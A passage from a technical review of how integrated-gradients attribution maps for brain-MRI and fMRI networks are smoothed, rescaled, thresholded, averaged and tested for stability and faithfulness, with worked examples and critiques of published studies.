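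Suppose the noise at each voxel has a standard deviation of σ and is independent of the noise at other voxels. With 1 mm voxels, a 4 mm FWHM kernel reduces the standard deviation to about 0.07σ, and an 8 mm kernel reduces it to about 0.02σ. If the researcher sets negative values to zero first, smoothing makes the noise more uniform but can't lower the 0.40σ noise floor described earlier, because a weighted average preserves the mean of the values.

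For example, if a broad region with a true effect of 0.5σ is surrounded by voxels with no effect, smoothing and then deleting negative values leaves the region at about 0.50σ and its surroundings at 0.03σ. Deleting negative values before smoothing leaves them at 0.70σ and 0.40σ. Siegel and colleagues took absolute values before smoothing, so their 4 mm kernel could not lower the noise floor, which is 0.80σ for absolute values. They used the kernel instead to soften the penalty for attributions just outside the correct region.

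The figure of 0.07σ is a best case, because the noise in real maps is often similar in neighbouring voxels. If the noise is already smooth to 4 mm FWHM, another 4 mm of smoothing reduces the noise only to about 59% of its previous level.

Smoothing can also cancel real signal, because networks often respond to borders with positive values on one side and negative values on the other, like the gradients around the multiple sclerosis lesions described earlier. The table shows the highest value left after smoothing flat bands of tissue 2 mm thick.

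| Pattern | Before smoothing | 4 mm FWHM | 8 mm FWHM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One band of +1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| A band of +1 beside a band of −1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| The same two bands, absolute values taken first | 1 | 0.76 | 0.44 |

Whether the second row shows a loss depends on the question. The two bands together add nothing to the output, so the smoothed map is right about the area's net contribution, but it nearly hides the network's use of the border. This can easily happen in the cortex, which is only a few millimetres thick, so it is worth looking at the unsmoothed map too.

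#### Evidence from photographs

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) tested smoothing on 2 × 2 grids of photographs. They measured the share of positive attribution for one photograph's class that fell in that photograph's quarter of the grid. A map that spreads attribution evenly scores 25%, and raw IG maps of the input scored little higher. On VGG11, a network without batch normalisation, smoothing the IG maps improved the score significantly, and wider kernels improved it more. With the widest kernel, IG scored higher than Grad-CAM. The rank correlation between the two methods' scores also rose from 0.34 to 0.80, meaning they tended to succeed and fail on the same images.

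Smoothing improved IG on ResNet18, which has batch normalisation, but did not help input × gradient there or on a version of VGG11 with batch normalisation added. Rao and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation centres each layer's inputs around zero, which makes the signs of individual contributions close to random and leaves the direction of the evidence in the biases. Input × gradient leaves out the biases, while IG accounts for the whole change in output, which may be why smoothing still helped IG. Their extended study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023), found the same pattern on the deeper networks VGG19 and ResNet152. Batch normalisation is common in brain-imaging networks, so smoothing may not improve the maps if input × gradient replaces IG to save computing time.

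These results support smoothing signed maps, but they can't be used to choose a kernel for brain scans. The widest kernel had an FWHM of about 151 pixels, a third of the image's width, which would be about 60 mm on a brain volume 182 mm wide. The task was also easy, since a map only had to highlight the correct quarter of the image.

#### Choosing a kernel for brain scans

In *Generating MRI-Derived CSF Proxy-Markers to Predict and Visualize Alzheimer's Disease Progression*, Abrol and Calhoun (2025) trained networks to predict the levels of amyloid and tau, two proteins linked to Alzheimer's disease, in the fluid around the brain. The input was a map of grey matter with 1.5 mm voxels, smoothed by 6 mm before training. They computed IG against a zero baseline and smoothed each person's IG map with a standard deviation of 2, which, measured in voxels, corresponds to an FWHM of about 7 mm. Blurs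 combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the signal from one point of tissue can spread over about 9 mm.

The amygdala was among the regions with the highest attributions. Abrol and Calhoun suggest that the network may be detecting subtle changes there that precede visible shrinkage. A simpler possibility is that smoothing spread some of the hippocampus's attribution into the amygdala, which lies directly in front of it. Comparing the two regions on the unsmoothed attribution maps would help separate these explanations, although the input would still be blurred.

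Researchers usually justify a wide kernel by arguing that it compensates for imperfect alignment between people. Jiménez-Farfán, Constantine-Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable 3D vision transformer framework for detecting brain anomalies in neuropsychiatric subtypes*, chose 8 mm for this reason in their maps of Parkinson's patients, following the convention in studies of grey-matter volume. They had aligned the scans only by shifting and rotating them, to avoid distorting the anatomy, which left more misalignment than warping them to a template would have. They also tried 4 and 6 mm and found that the main regions looked broadly the same. This is weak evidence that kernel width matters little for their IG maps, because they compared the maps by eye and the published examples use only guided backpropagation.

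### Rescaling

Researchers rescale maps so that a person with large attributions doesn't dominate the group average. Three scalings are common:

| Scaling | Formula for a value v | Where zero ends up in a map with both signs | What sets the scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Min–max | (v − min) / (max − min) | Anywhere between 0 and 1 | The two most extreme voxels |
| 99th percentile | v / 99th percentile of the magnitudes | 0 | The voxel at the edge of the top 1% |
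| Sum of magnitudes | v / sum of all magnitudes | 0 | Every voxel, including noise |

Min–max scaling is a poor choice for signed maps because it can move zero to a different value in each map. Zero becomes 0.25 in a map that runs from −1 to 3, and 0.75 in one that runs from −3 to 1. A value of +1 in the first map and −1 in the second both become 0.5, so evidence for and against a diagnosis get the same number. The average of the scaled maps then depends on the arbitrary position of each person's zero as well as on their attributions.

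Abrol and Calhoun scaled each smoothed map to the range from 0 to 1, so the scaled maps can't contain negative values. But they report positive attributions for amyloid and negative ones for tau. They may have read the signs from the maps before scaling, or scaled only the magnitudes and then restored the signs. Anyone reproducing the figures would need to know which they did.

Camacho, Wilms and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting macro- and micro-structural brain changes for improved Parkinson's disease classification*, used SmoothGrad rather than IG, but their processing raises the same issue. They averaged the gradients over 25 noisy copies of each person's images, applied min–max scaling, averaged over people and removed everything below 0.5. They do not mention taking absolute values. If the gradients kept their signs, a cut-off of 0.5 would correspond to +1 in the first example above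 and −1 in the second. The cut-off would be easier to interpret if they used magnitudes, because a gradient of zero would stay at or near 0 after scaling.

Scaling by the 99th percentile of the magnitudes preserves the signs. It is also less vulnerable to stray values than min–max scaling, where one extreme voxel among millions can shrink all the other values. Dividing by the sum of magnitudes turns each value into a share of the total, but weak noise across the whole brain can make up much of that total. Suppose a region has 10,000 voxels, each with an attribution of 1, and noise with an average magnitude of 0.01 covers another 1.8 million voxels. The region's share is 10,000 / 28,000, or 36%. If the noise doubles in magnitude, the share falls to 22%, although the region's attributions haven't changed. Smoothing the signed map before summing the magnitudes reduces this problem.

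#### Comparisons between groups

Scaling each person's map by its own factor removes differences in overall size between the maps. For example, if two maps have the same spatial pattern, but one patient's predicted age is 10 years above the baseline's and the other's is 5 years above it, the scaled maps are identical.

Scaling can also create differences. The next table gives the contributions of two regions to predicted age, first in years and then after two kinds of scaling.

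| Region | Control, years | Patient, years | Control, divided by maximum | Patient, divided by maximum | Control, share of sum | Patient, share of sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hippocampus | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Edge of the ventricles | 4 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

The hippocampus adds two years in both people, but after scaling it looks less important in the patient. Dividing by the maximum also hides the real difference at the ventricles. Dividing by the 99th percentile has much the same effect here, which complicates Siegel and colleagues' comparison of multiple sclerosis patients and controls. SmoothGrad gave the ventricles less weight in patients, which may mean that the values there were lower or that the values elsewhere that set the 99th percentile were higher.

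Camacho and colleagues used scaled maps to compare early and later Parkinson's disease. In early patients, the maps had slightly higher values for diffusion images, which reflect microscopic tissue structure, and slightly lower values for images of brain shape and volume. They connect this with the idea that microscopic damage comes first. But if they scaled all six of a person's images together, a stronger signal in one kind of image would lower the scaled values of the others, so both findings could reflect a single difference. If they scaled each image separately, the values would not be comparable between kinds of image.

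The simplest option for maps from a single network is to leave them unscaled, because its IG attributions are already in the same unit for everyone. If several networks have outputs of different sizes, dividing each network's maps by one constant makes the networks comparable and keeps the differences between people. That constant could be the sum of absolute attributions in each map, averaged over all participants.

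### Thresholding

A threshold t sets values with magnitude below t to zero and keeps the rest. Researchers usually choose t as a percentile, which fixes the number of voxels in the figure in advance. A brain has about 1.8 million voxels at 1 mm resolution, so a 99th-percentile threshold always leaves about 18,000 of them, or 18 cm³, even if the network is untrained. A percentile threshold therefore shows where the largest magnitudes are, but not whether any of them are large enough to matter. Smoothing also turns noise into rounded clusters that can look like anatomy.

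The percentile also depends on which voxels the software counts. The brain fills about a quarter of a volume of 7.2 million voxels. If the background is zero and the software counts it, a 90th-percentile threshold keeps up to 720,000 voxels, which is about 40% of the brain instead of 10%.

Siegel and colleagues varied the threshold from the 0th percentile, which removes nothing, to the 99th, and found that it had little effect on how the attribution methods ranked in their benchmark. The choice of threshold is therefore unlikely to explain why one method did better than another. It still matters in a published figure, where a slightly higher threshold can remove a whole region from the list of findings.

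Thresholding before smoothing favours isolated spikes over extended regions. Suppose the threshold is t, one voxel has a value of 3t, and every voxel in a 3 × 3 × 3 block elsewhere has a value of 0.9t. Thresholding first removes the block and leaves only the spike to be smoothed. After smoothing first with a 4 mm kernel, the block peaks at about 0.22t and the spike at 0.04t, so a threshold suited to the smoothed map keeps the block. Jiménez-Farfán and colleagues thresholded each IG map at its 90th percentile, normalised it and then smoothed it. They did this because the maps were full of fine-grained noise, but smoothing the signed attributions first would have removed such noise with less risk of losing weak, extended contributions.

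Thresholding each person's map before averaging causes a similar problem. If the threshold is t, a voxel at 0.9t in everyone averages zero, while a voxel at 2t in 30% of people and zero in the rest averages 0.6t. Averaging first gives 0.9t and 0.6t, which ranks the consistent voxel higher.

### Averaging

Suppose a voxel's attributions in four people are +2, −2, +1 and −1. The signed average is 0, the positive-only average is 0.75 and the average magnitude is 1.5. If all four people had +0.75 instead, all three averages would be 0.75. The positive-only average therefore doesn't distinguish a voxel with no consistent direction from one that raises the output in everyone, but the signed average and the average magnitude together do.

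Rahman, Shuva and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation*, predicted adolescents' cognitive test scores from regional brain measurements, not voxels. They averaged the signed attributions over the test participants in each of five cross-validation folds, then over the folds, and only then took the absolute value. The four people above would get a score of 0. They acknowledge that this order "permits cancellation across participants and folds" and describe the score as net attribution. They report the direction separately, using the sign of the average IG value.

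The later steps are harder to interpret. Rahman, Shuva and colleagues applied min–max scaling to the magnitudes and averaged the scores from IG, the raw gradient and input × gradient, which mixes shares of the output with sensitivity to small changes. For the structural scans, they then summed the scores of all measurements in each region. A cortical region has up to 16 measurements and a deeper region only 5, so the sum favors cortical regions regardless of what the network has learned. A region's summed magnitude and net sign can also mislead when read together. If two measurements contribute +0.6 and −0.5, the summed magnitude is 1.1 and the net sign is positive, so the region looks strongly positive even though its net contribution is only +0.1.

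The average also depends on which people are included. Camacho and colleagues averaged only correctly classified people, and their network missed about a fifth of the patients in the test set. *Rhamba*, a resting-state fMRI study, also excluded misclassified people, to make the explanations more reliable. In a binary classifier, this selects people whose attributions add up to the correct side of the decision, so the average overstates how consistently the evidence points that way. When accuracy is low, a correct classification is also weak evidence that the network used relevant features. In the schizophrenia tests, several versions of the *Rhamba* network were right 62.5% of the time. A classifier that recognised a quarter of the people and guessed the rest would do equally well, and more than half of its correct answers would be luck. A separate average for the misclassified people would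 show what contributed to the errors.

### Five published pipelines

The table lists the operations in the order in which each study applied them after computing gradients or attributions.

| Study | Order of operations | What the result can show | What it can't show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abrol and Calhoun, Alzheimer's markers | Smooth by about 7 mm; scale each person's map to 0–1; compare groups | Broad regions that rank high within a person's map | How much a region changed the predicted protein level; its sign, unless read before scaling |
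| Jiménez-Farfán and colleagues, Parkinson's subtypes | Square; average five noisy copies; keep the top 10%; normalise; smooth by 8 mm; compare groups | Where the strongest attributions differ between groups | Direction; weak contributions spread over a large area |
| Camacho and colleagues, Parkinson's diagnosis | Average 25 noisy copies; min–max scale; average correctly classified people; cut off at 0.5 | Places where scaled sensitivity is high on average | Shares of the output; direction; evidence behind wrong diagnoses |
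| *Rhamba*, psychiatric diagnosis from fMRI | Square; smooth; average over time; normalise; average over people and five runs; keep the top percentile | Regions with large attributions of either sign | Direction; timing; whether the top regions rise above noise |
| Rahman, Shuva and colleagues, cognitive scores | Average signed values over people and folds; take magnitudes; min–max scale; average three methods | Measurements with a consistent net effect, plus its direction | Effects that differ in direction between people; effects in test-score points |

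Only the last of the five pipelines clearly lets positive and negative values cancel across people before it discards the signs. The two that square the attributions smooth them afterwards, so the smoothing doesn't remove the noise floor.

### A recommended order

Operations that let signs cancel should come before operations that remove signs or small values. For a map of voxels, this gives the following order:

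1. Save the signed map in its original units and check that it adds up to the difference in outputs. Later steps can break completeness, so the check is only useful here.
2. Bring the maps into a common space if the scans are not already aligned. Averaging misaligned maps makes neighbouring structures cancel or blur together.
3. Smooth the signed maps with a kernel no wider than the alignment error requires, and repeat the analysis with a narrower one. For a score per region, add up the unsmoothed attributions inside the region instead, because the sum already averages out noise and smoothing would bring in values from next door.
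4. Leave the values in their original units if possible. If networks differ in scale, use one constant per network. If the question is only about spatial pattern, divide each smoothed map by its sum of magnitudes and describe the results as shares.
5. Average over networks for each person, then over people. Calculate the standard deviation over people as well, and keep correct and incorrect predictions separate.
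6. Make positive-only or magnitude versions from the signed average, if the figure needs them.
7. Apply the threshold last, with the same value for positive and negative attributions and for every group. Give the value in the map's units as well as the percentile, and publish the map without the threshold.

Smoothing and averaging give the same result in either order if every map is smoothed with the same kernel and none is rescaled separately, so a researcher can average first to save time. If patients' lesions lie in different places, or their attributions differ in direction, the researcher needs an additional map, which can be made by smoothing each person's signed map, taking its magnitude and then averaging. This map still has a noise floor, but it is much lower than it would be without smoothing before taking the magnitude.

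## Testing whether the map repeats

To test stability, a researcher changes one thing, recomputes the maps and measures how similar they are to the originals. The interpretation of any difference depends on what the researcher changed.

| What changes | What stays the same | What a difference between the maps can mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random seed of training | Training data, architecture, scan | Training reached a different solution |
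| Training data, such as another cross-validation fold | Architecture, scan | The solution depends on who was in the sample |
| Repeat scan on the same scanner | Network, person | Image noise, head position or movement affects the map |
| Repeat scan on another scanner | Network, person | The network responds to the scanner |
| A little noise added to the scan | Network, underlying scan | The gradient is erratic around this scan |
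| Baseline | Network, scan | The two maps answer different questions |
| Attribution method | Network, scan | The methods define a voxel's part differently, or one of them is wrong |

Models trained on different folds usually also have different random seeds, so comparing their maps measures the combined effect of the training data and the seed. Retraining on the same fold with a new seed measures the effect of the seed alone.

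Some attribution methods also have random steps or adjustable settings. IG with a fixed baseline and number of steps gives practically the same map every time, but versions that use noisy copies of the scan or random baselines do not. *SAM* (2020) found that one method for photographs produced maps that were highly sensitive to its blur radius and number of iterations. These settings need to stay fixed while the researcher tests anything else.

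### When a different map is correct

Suppose the left and right hippocampus shrink by the same amount in every patient. One network uses only the left hippocampus and another uses only the right, each with a weight of −2. If both sides are 0.3 darker than in the healthy baseline, the first network's map has +0.6 on the left and 0 on the right, and the second's has the reverse. The two networks make the same prediction for everyone, and both maps are correct, but the maps highlight opposite sides of the brain.

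*Agree to Disagree* (2021) found this kind of variation outside brain imaging. Explanations for networks with identical architectures differed when the random seed or the order of the training examples changed. Explanations for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, were very consistent. Training a standard support vector machine produces essentially the same solution each time, so the contrast suggests that much of the variation came from the networks rather than the explanation method.

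Retraining with a different random seed tests the network and the attribution method together. A map that changes with the seed is acceptable for explaining one particular network, but not for identifying the regions affected by a disease, because the seed has nothing to do with the disease.

### Measures of similarity

Five measures are common:

- Voxel correlation is Pearson's r between the values of two maps over all voxels. It ignores differences in overall scale.
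- Rank correlation of regions, or Spearman's ρ, compares the order of the regions after the researcher has reduced each map to one score per region.
- Overlap of top voxels compares the sets A and B that remain when each map keeps its highest fraction q. The Dice coefficient is 2|A∩B| / (|A| + |B|), and intersection over union (IoU) is |A∩B| / |A∪B|.
- Distance between average maps is usually the L2 norm, √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)². It is 0 for identical maps and has no upper limit.
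- The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is roughly the share of the variation that comes from real differences between the things measured, such as voxels, and not from disagreement between repetitions. Perfect agreement gives 1.

Overlap depends heavily on the threshold. Two unrelated maps have an expected Dice coefficient about equal to the fraction of voxels kept, which is 0.05 for the top 5% and 0.25 for the top 25%. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) therefore uses three thresholds, the top 5%, 15% and 25%, as well as the correlation. It compared ten seeds per architecture on photographs. For LIME, a method that hides parts of an image and fits a simple model to the changes in output, the maps correlated at about 0.85, so retraining does not always change the map much.

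L2 distances are hard to compare between methods. In maps scaled to their maximum, one extreme voxel shrinks all the other values, so the distance between two such maps is small even if they disagree about the rest of the brain.

### Why unrelated networks can have similar maps

Every network in a comparison processes the same brain scans, so the shared anatomy can make their maps similar. Suppose two networks have independent gradients that are pure noise. The baseline is black, and the brain fills a quarter of the volume. Half of the brain is white matter with an intensity of 0.9, and the other half is grey matter with an intensity of 0.6. The table gives the expected voxel correlation between the two IG maps, assuming the tissue regions are much wider than the smoothing kernel.

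| Maps compared | Brain voxels only | Whole volume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed, with or without smoothing | 0 | 0 |
| Magnitude, unsmoothed | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| Magnitude, then 4 mm smoothing | 0.94 | above 0.99 |

The signed maps are unrelated, as they should be. The magnitude maps share the anatomical noise pattern described earlier, and smoothing removes the random variation that hid it. Positive-only maps give a similar result, with a correlation of 0.80 over brain voxels after smoothing. Including the empty background raises the correlation further, because both maps are zero there. A correlation of 0.9 between two smoothed magnitude maps may therefore give no information about the networks.

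The remedy is to measure the same similarity for networks that have learned nothing relevant, and to process their maps the same way. These networks can have random weights or be trained on shuffled diagnoses. If the real networks' maps correlate at 0.90 and those from networks trained on shuffled diagnoses correlate at 0.85, little of the 0.90 comes from what the real networks learned about the disease.

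Some attribution methods need this comparison even for unprocessed maps. *Playing the network backward* (2026) replaced a network's layers with random ones, starting from the output, and confirmed earlier findings that some methods' maps keep their structure when the whole network is random. Maps from those methods will also look stable across seeds.

### Retraining on brain scans

Eitel and Ritter (2019), in *Testing the robustness of attribution methods for convolutional neural networks*, trained the same three-dimensional network ten times to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy controls. They had 969 T1-weighted scans from 344 people and set aside 30 people from each group for testing. The ten networks averaged 86.7% balanced accuracy, ranging from 83.1% to 90.1%. Only some of the guided backpropagation maps highlighted the hippocampus when averaged over correctly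 identified patients.

They then ranked brain regions by three measures and counted how many of the top ten each pair of networks shared. The measures were the sum of the absolute values in a region, the density, which is that sum divided by the region's size, and the gain, which is the patients' sum divided by the controls' sum.

| Method | Sum | Density | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input × gradient | 72.6% | 69.0% | 46.4% |
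| Guided backpropagation | 96.6% | 80.6% | 68.6% |
| LRP | 96.8% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Occlusion | 84.6% | 74.2% | 67.8% |

The near-perfect agreement in the first column is weaker evidence of repeatability than it appears, because a sum of absolute values grows with the size of the region. Even maps of pure noise would tend to rank the same large regions highest. Eitel and Ritter found that large regions such as the cerebral white matter and cerebellum received the most attribution. The gain is closer to what a clinical reader wants to know, but it was the least repeatable measure for every method.

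LRP and guided backpropagation also had the smallest distances between average maps, and Eitel and Ritter consider methods with similar results across retrainings highly preferable. That preference is questionable because a faithful method should produce different maps if the ten networks used different regions, and a method that hardly responds to the network would score best. The comparison did not include IG. Of the four methods tested, input × gradient is the most similar to IG and was the least consistent in all three columns, but IG's maps may be more or less stable.

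Thibeau-Sutre, Colliot and colleagues (2019), in *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks*, found more direct evidence that retrained networks use different regions. Their network detected Alzheimer's disease from maps of grey matter. They used masks instead of gradients, searching for the smallest smooth mask that made the network classify patients as healthy when the masked voxels were filled with artificial grey matter. They trained five networks on different folds and five on the first fold.

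They compared the masks by the cosine similarity of their densities in 120 regions, where 1 means the same distribution over regions and 0 means no region in common. They also applied one network's mask to the scans given to another and recorded the probability the second network still assigned to the correct diagnosis. A high probability means the mask had little effect.

| Masks compared | Similarity by region | Probability of the correct diagnosis under the other mask |
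| --- | --- | --- |
| Same patient at different visits, one network | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| Different patients, one network | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Reruns of one fold | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Different folds | 0.65 | 0.78 |

Maps from networks retrained on identical data differed about as much as maps from networks trained on different folds, so the seed and the course of training mattered more than the choice of participants. The networks trained on different folds had similar balanced accuracies on the test set, from 0.86 to 0.90. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues give no separate accuracies for the retrained networks.

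The last column shows that when the tissue one network needed was filled in, the other networks could still mostly recognise the disease. This suggests that the networks relied on partly different voxels, although an optimised mask may also exploit a weakness peculiar to one network. The masks were still partly consistent. For all five folds, the five most heavily masked regions included at least one hippocampus and one parahippocampal gyrus, the strip of cortex beside it.

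Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues conclude from the similarities by region that retraining changed the mask more than switching patients did. The comparison is not quite fair, because the penalties on size and roughness were 100 times as strong for individual patients' masks as for group masks.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Biomarker Research*, trained ten networks with different seeds on scans of 166 people with Alzheimer's disease and 512 controls. They compared six methods, including input × gradient and Gradient SHAP, which approximates IG averaged over several baselines. They ranked the voxels in each map and calculated the ICC across the ten networks, which did not exceed 0.5 for any method.

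Some of the disagreement between the maps may come from the networks, which performed poorly. Their overall accuracy was 75%, while labeling everyone in the dataset healthy would be right 76% of the time. Maps from networks that have learned little can't be expected to agree. Shi and colleagues also argue that comparing ranks reduces the influence of networks learning different features. Ranking removes differences in scale, but if one network uses the hippocampus and another the ventricles, the ranks will still differ.

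How the scans are prepared can affect how well the maps agree. Cho and Wallraven (2022), in *Do pre-processing and augmentation help explainability?*, trained a brain-age network with 100 seeds in each of four setups, using 1,452 scans. They computed guided backpropagation maps and counted the voxels that ranked highly for more than half of the seeds. Aligning the scans to a template increased this number considerably, and augmentation (training the network on randomly flipped and deformed scans) increased it slightly further. Alignment also shifted the highlighted regions from mostly the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, to mostly the ventricles and other deep structures.

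More data may also help. *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning* (2021) used 10,000 training scans to classify people by age and sex. It repeated the training 20 times with new random samples and describes the relevance of brain regions as robust. Scores for whole regions are easier to reproduce than scores for single voxels, so this result is consistent with the weaker agreement in the Alzheimer's studies.

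Recent studies of fMRI and MRI volumes often average IG maps over several networks, as Maddox and colleagues and *Rhamba* did. Averaging makes the final map more repeatable, but the average doesn't show whether the individual maps agreed. To find out, a study has to compare them before averaging.

### Repeat scans

Bhat, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Is Individualized Functional-Network Attribution in Resting-State fMRI Cognitive Prediction*, tested whether a person's attributions repeat from one scan to another. Their model predicted two cognitive test scores from the correlations in activity between 200 brain areas. They set all connections of one functional brain network to zero and recorded how much the predicted score changed, rather than using IG. They did this for seven networks in each person, then compared the order of the seven values between scans, keeping the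 model fixed.

| Comparison | First test score | Second test score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two halves of one scanning session | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Same person at different visits | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Different people | 0.46 | 0.47 |

The last row shows that attributions from two different people correlated at about 0.46, so only about 0.15 of the correlation between visits was specific to the person. The first row doesn't show this, and on its own would make the attributions look almost perfectly reliable. The person-specific part was real, since none of 10,000 random pairings of people reached the average for matching pairs, but it is small for anyone who wants to use the attributions as a personal biomarker.

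Measurement error accounts for only part of the drop between visits. The visits were a median of two years apart, and the participants were older people, some with dementia, so their brains may have changed. Bhat and colleagues harmonised the original training data across scanning protocols, but not the data from the repeat visits. The model was also weak, explaining only 5% and 9% of the variation in the two scores. A better model might produce attributions more specific to each person.

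It makes sense to check whether the prediction repeats before checking the IG map. *Repeatability and reproducibility of brain age estimates in multiple sclerosis* (2025) scanned people twice on each of three scanners and applied three brain-age models. The ICC was above 0.94 for repeat scans on the same scanner but fell to 0.61 for one model when the scanner changed. If a new scanner raises someone's predicted age by three years, and the network and baseline stay the same, the sums of the two IG maps must also differ by three years because of completeness. Equal predictions don't guarantee equal maps, however, because differences in separate regions can cancel.

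### Agreement between attribution methods

Guo, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *Anatomic Interpretability in Neuroimage Deep Learning*, compared seven methods, including IG, on a brain-age network trained and tested on scans of 13,394 healthy people. The network's average error on the test set was 3.3 years. They used 50 steps and a zero baseline for IG, and took absolute values for every method. They computed maps for the healthy test participants and for 214 people with mild traumatic brain injury.

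In both groups, IG, Gradient SHAP, input × gradient and the masked gradient highlighted the ventricles and cortex. The raw gradient, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM mostly highlighted areas outside the brain. Guo and colleagues consider IG the most anatomically informative method.

They also ran a test with a partly known answer. They artificially enlarged the ventricles in 3,027 training scans, by a larger amount in older people, and trained a new network on those scans. They then compared the network's maps for 370 other people with the average change they had made to the scans. The numbers are differences from the masked gradient's score.

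| Method | Correlation with the change | Similarity of the two distributions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | +87% | +78% |
| Input × gradient | +56% | +40% |
| Gradient SHAP | −10% | +1% |
| Raw gradient | −163% | −95% |

The masked gradient is the raw gradient with every value outside the brain set to zero. Inside the brain the two maps are identical, so the background accounts for the whole gap between them. The background may also explain much of the agreement among the four better methods, since multiplying by the scan also sets an empty background to zero.

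The comparison with input × gradient is more interesting, with IG's correlation about 20% higher. But percentages don't show how high the correlations were, since a rise from 0.10 to 0.19 and a rise from 0.40 to 0.75 are both close to 87%. The comparison also used only one network for each training set, so another seed might change the order of the closer methods. Their Dice overlaps barely differed, with IG only 0.4% above the masked gradient.

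*MAC-Net* found much stronger agreement in 2026, using task fMRI from 6,500 adolescents. The rank correlation between each pair of IG, DeepLift and input × gradient exceeded 0.996 for all three measures of intelligence. The inputs were 1,786 regional measurements, from 94 regions under 19 task conditions, rather than volumes.

This agreement is weak evidence that the attributions are correct. All three methods used the same trained models and the same baseline of zero, the training average after standardisation. If a model is close to linear, all three give input i the value wᵢxᵢ, its weight times its standardised value. Averaging absolute values over participants then gives |wᵢ| times the average of |xᵢ|. Standardised measurements have similar average magnitudes, so the ranking of inputs mostly follows the size of their weights. The three methods would therefore produce similar rankings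 even if training had produced misleading weights.

The five folds provide a better test because their models differ. The leading measurements kept some importance in every fold, but their order changed. *MAC-Net* cautions that attribution can shift between correlated measurements with little effect on the prediction, and that agreement between gradient methods does not establish biological validity.

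The 0.996 figure can't be assumed to hold for a deep network on whole volumes. Such networks can be far from linear, and related methods have disagreed on them, as DeepLift and LRP did about the ventricles in multiple sclerosis. Comparing methods is most useful for catching mistakes. If IG and DeepLift differ greatly on a nearly linear model with the same baseline, one of the calculations is probably wrong.

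### How many networks to train

The number of networks needed depends on how much their maps vary. If the maps of single networks correlate at r on average, the expected correlation between the averages of two separate sets of K networks is

r_K = K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing. It assumes that the maps have similar variance and that all pairs of networks agree about equally well.

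| Correlation between single maps | Average of 5 networks | Average of 10 networks | Average of 20 networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Ten networks are a reasonable start because they provide 45 pairs to compare, whereas five provide only 10. Ten is also feasible for full brain volumes, since Hofmann and colleagues trained ten networks for each of three types of MRI scan. If r is 0.2, the researcher should train more networks or limit the claims to large regions.

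All ten networks should use the same training data, so that only the seed and the order of the examples differ. A separate set of folds can then test how the sample affects the maps. The analysis should include every network that meets a minimum accuracy chosen in advance. *Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps* (2026) used maps only from the best-performing fold of each architecture, so its results don't show how the maps vary between folds.

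For each test participant, the researcher computes ten signed maps, one from each network, using the same baseline, and compares them in pairs over brain voxels before averaging them. The average map explains the mean prediction of the ten networks, so the paper should also report the accuracy of that mean prediction. The r in the formula should be calculated from these signed maps with little or no smoothing. Magnitude maps would give a higher r because of shared anatomy, which would make too few networks look sufficient.

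A report should include the median and range of the pairwise correlations, the same numbers for networks trained on shuffled labels, and each network's accuracy. For each region, it should give the mean signed attribution, its standard deviation across networks, and the number of networks that agree on the sign. If the signs were random, at least nine of ten networks would agree in about 2% of regions, or about two regions in an atlas of 100. If repeat scans exist, the report should also give the similarity between maps from the same person and between maps from different people.

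## Testing whether the map shows what the model uses

Ten retrained networks can produce nearly identical maps that are all wrong about what the networks use. To test whether a map faithfully shows what a network uses, a researcher has to change something that should matter and check the effect. Deletion tests replace the voxels that the map ranks highest and measure how far the network's output falls. Randomisation tests scramble the network's weights or training labels and check whether the map changes.

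### How a deletion test works

1. Compute the map for a scan from someone the network did not train on, and record the output.
2. Sort the voxels by attribution.
3. Replace the first few per cent with a neutral value, run the network again and record the new output.
4. Continue down the ranking, often until 30–50% of the voxels have new values.
5. Plot the output, or the accuracy over many scans, against the share of voxels replaced. An early, steep fall means a small area under the curve and a good ranking.
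6. Repeat the test with a random ranking for comparison.

An insertion test does the reverse. It starts with every voxel set to the neutral value and restores the highest-ranked voxels first, so a good ranking makes the output rise early.

The result depends on how step 2 treats signs. In the earlier four-voxel example, the patient's disease score is 0.5 and the average healthy brain's is −0.3. With the healthy brain as the baseline, the attributions are +0.6 for the hippocampus, +0.4 for the edge of a ventricle, −0.3 for the preserved cortex and +0.1 for the voxel that is brighter in patients. The table shows the score as healthy values replace the patient's, one voxel at a time.

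| Voxels replaced | Most positive first | Most negative first | Largest magnitude first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −0.1 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.6 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 4 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

If a signed map is accurate, replacing the most positive voxels first should lower the model's score as fast as possible, and replacing the most negative first should raise it. Running both orders tests both the positive and the negative values. A positive-only map allows only the first test, because it assigns zero to preserved cortex as well as to voxels that have no effect.

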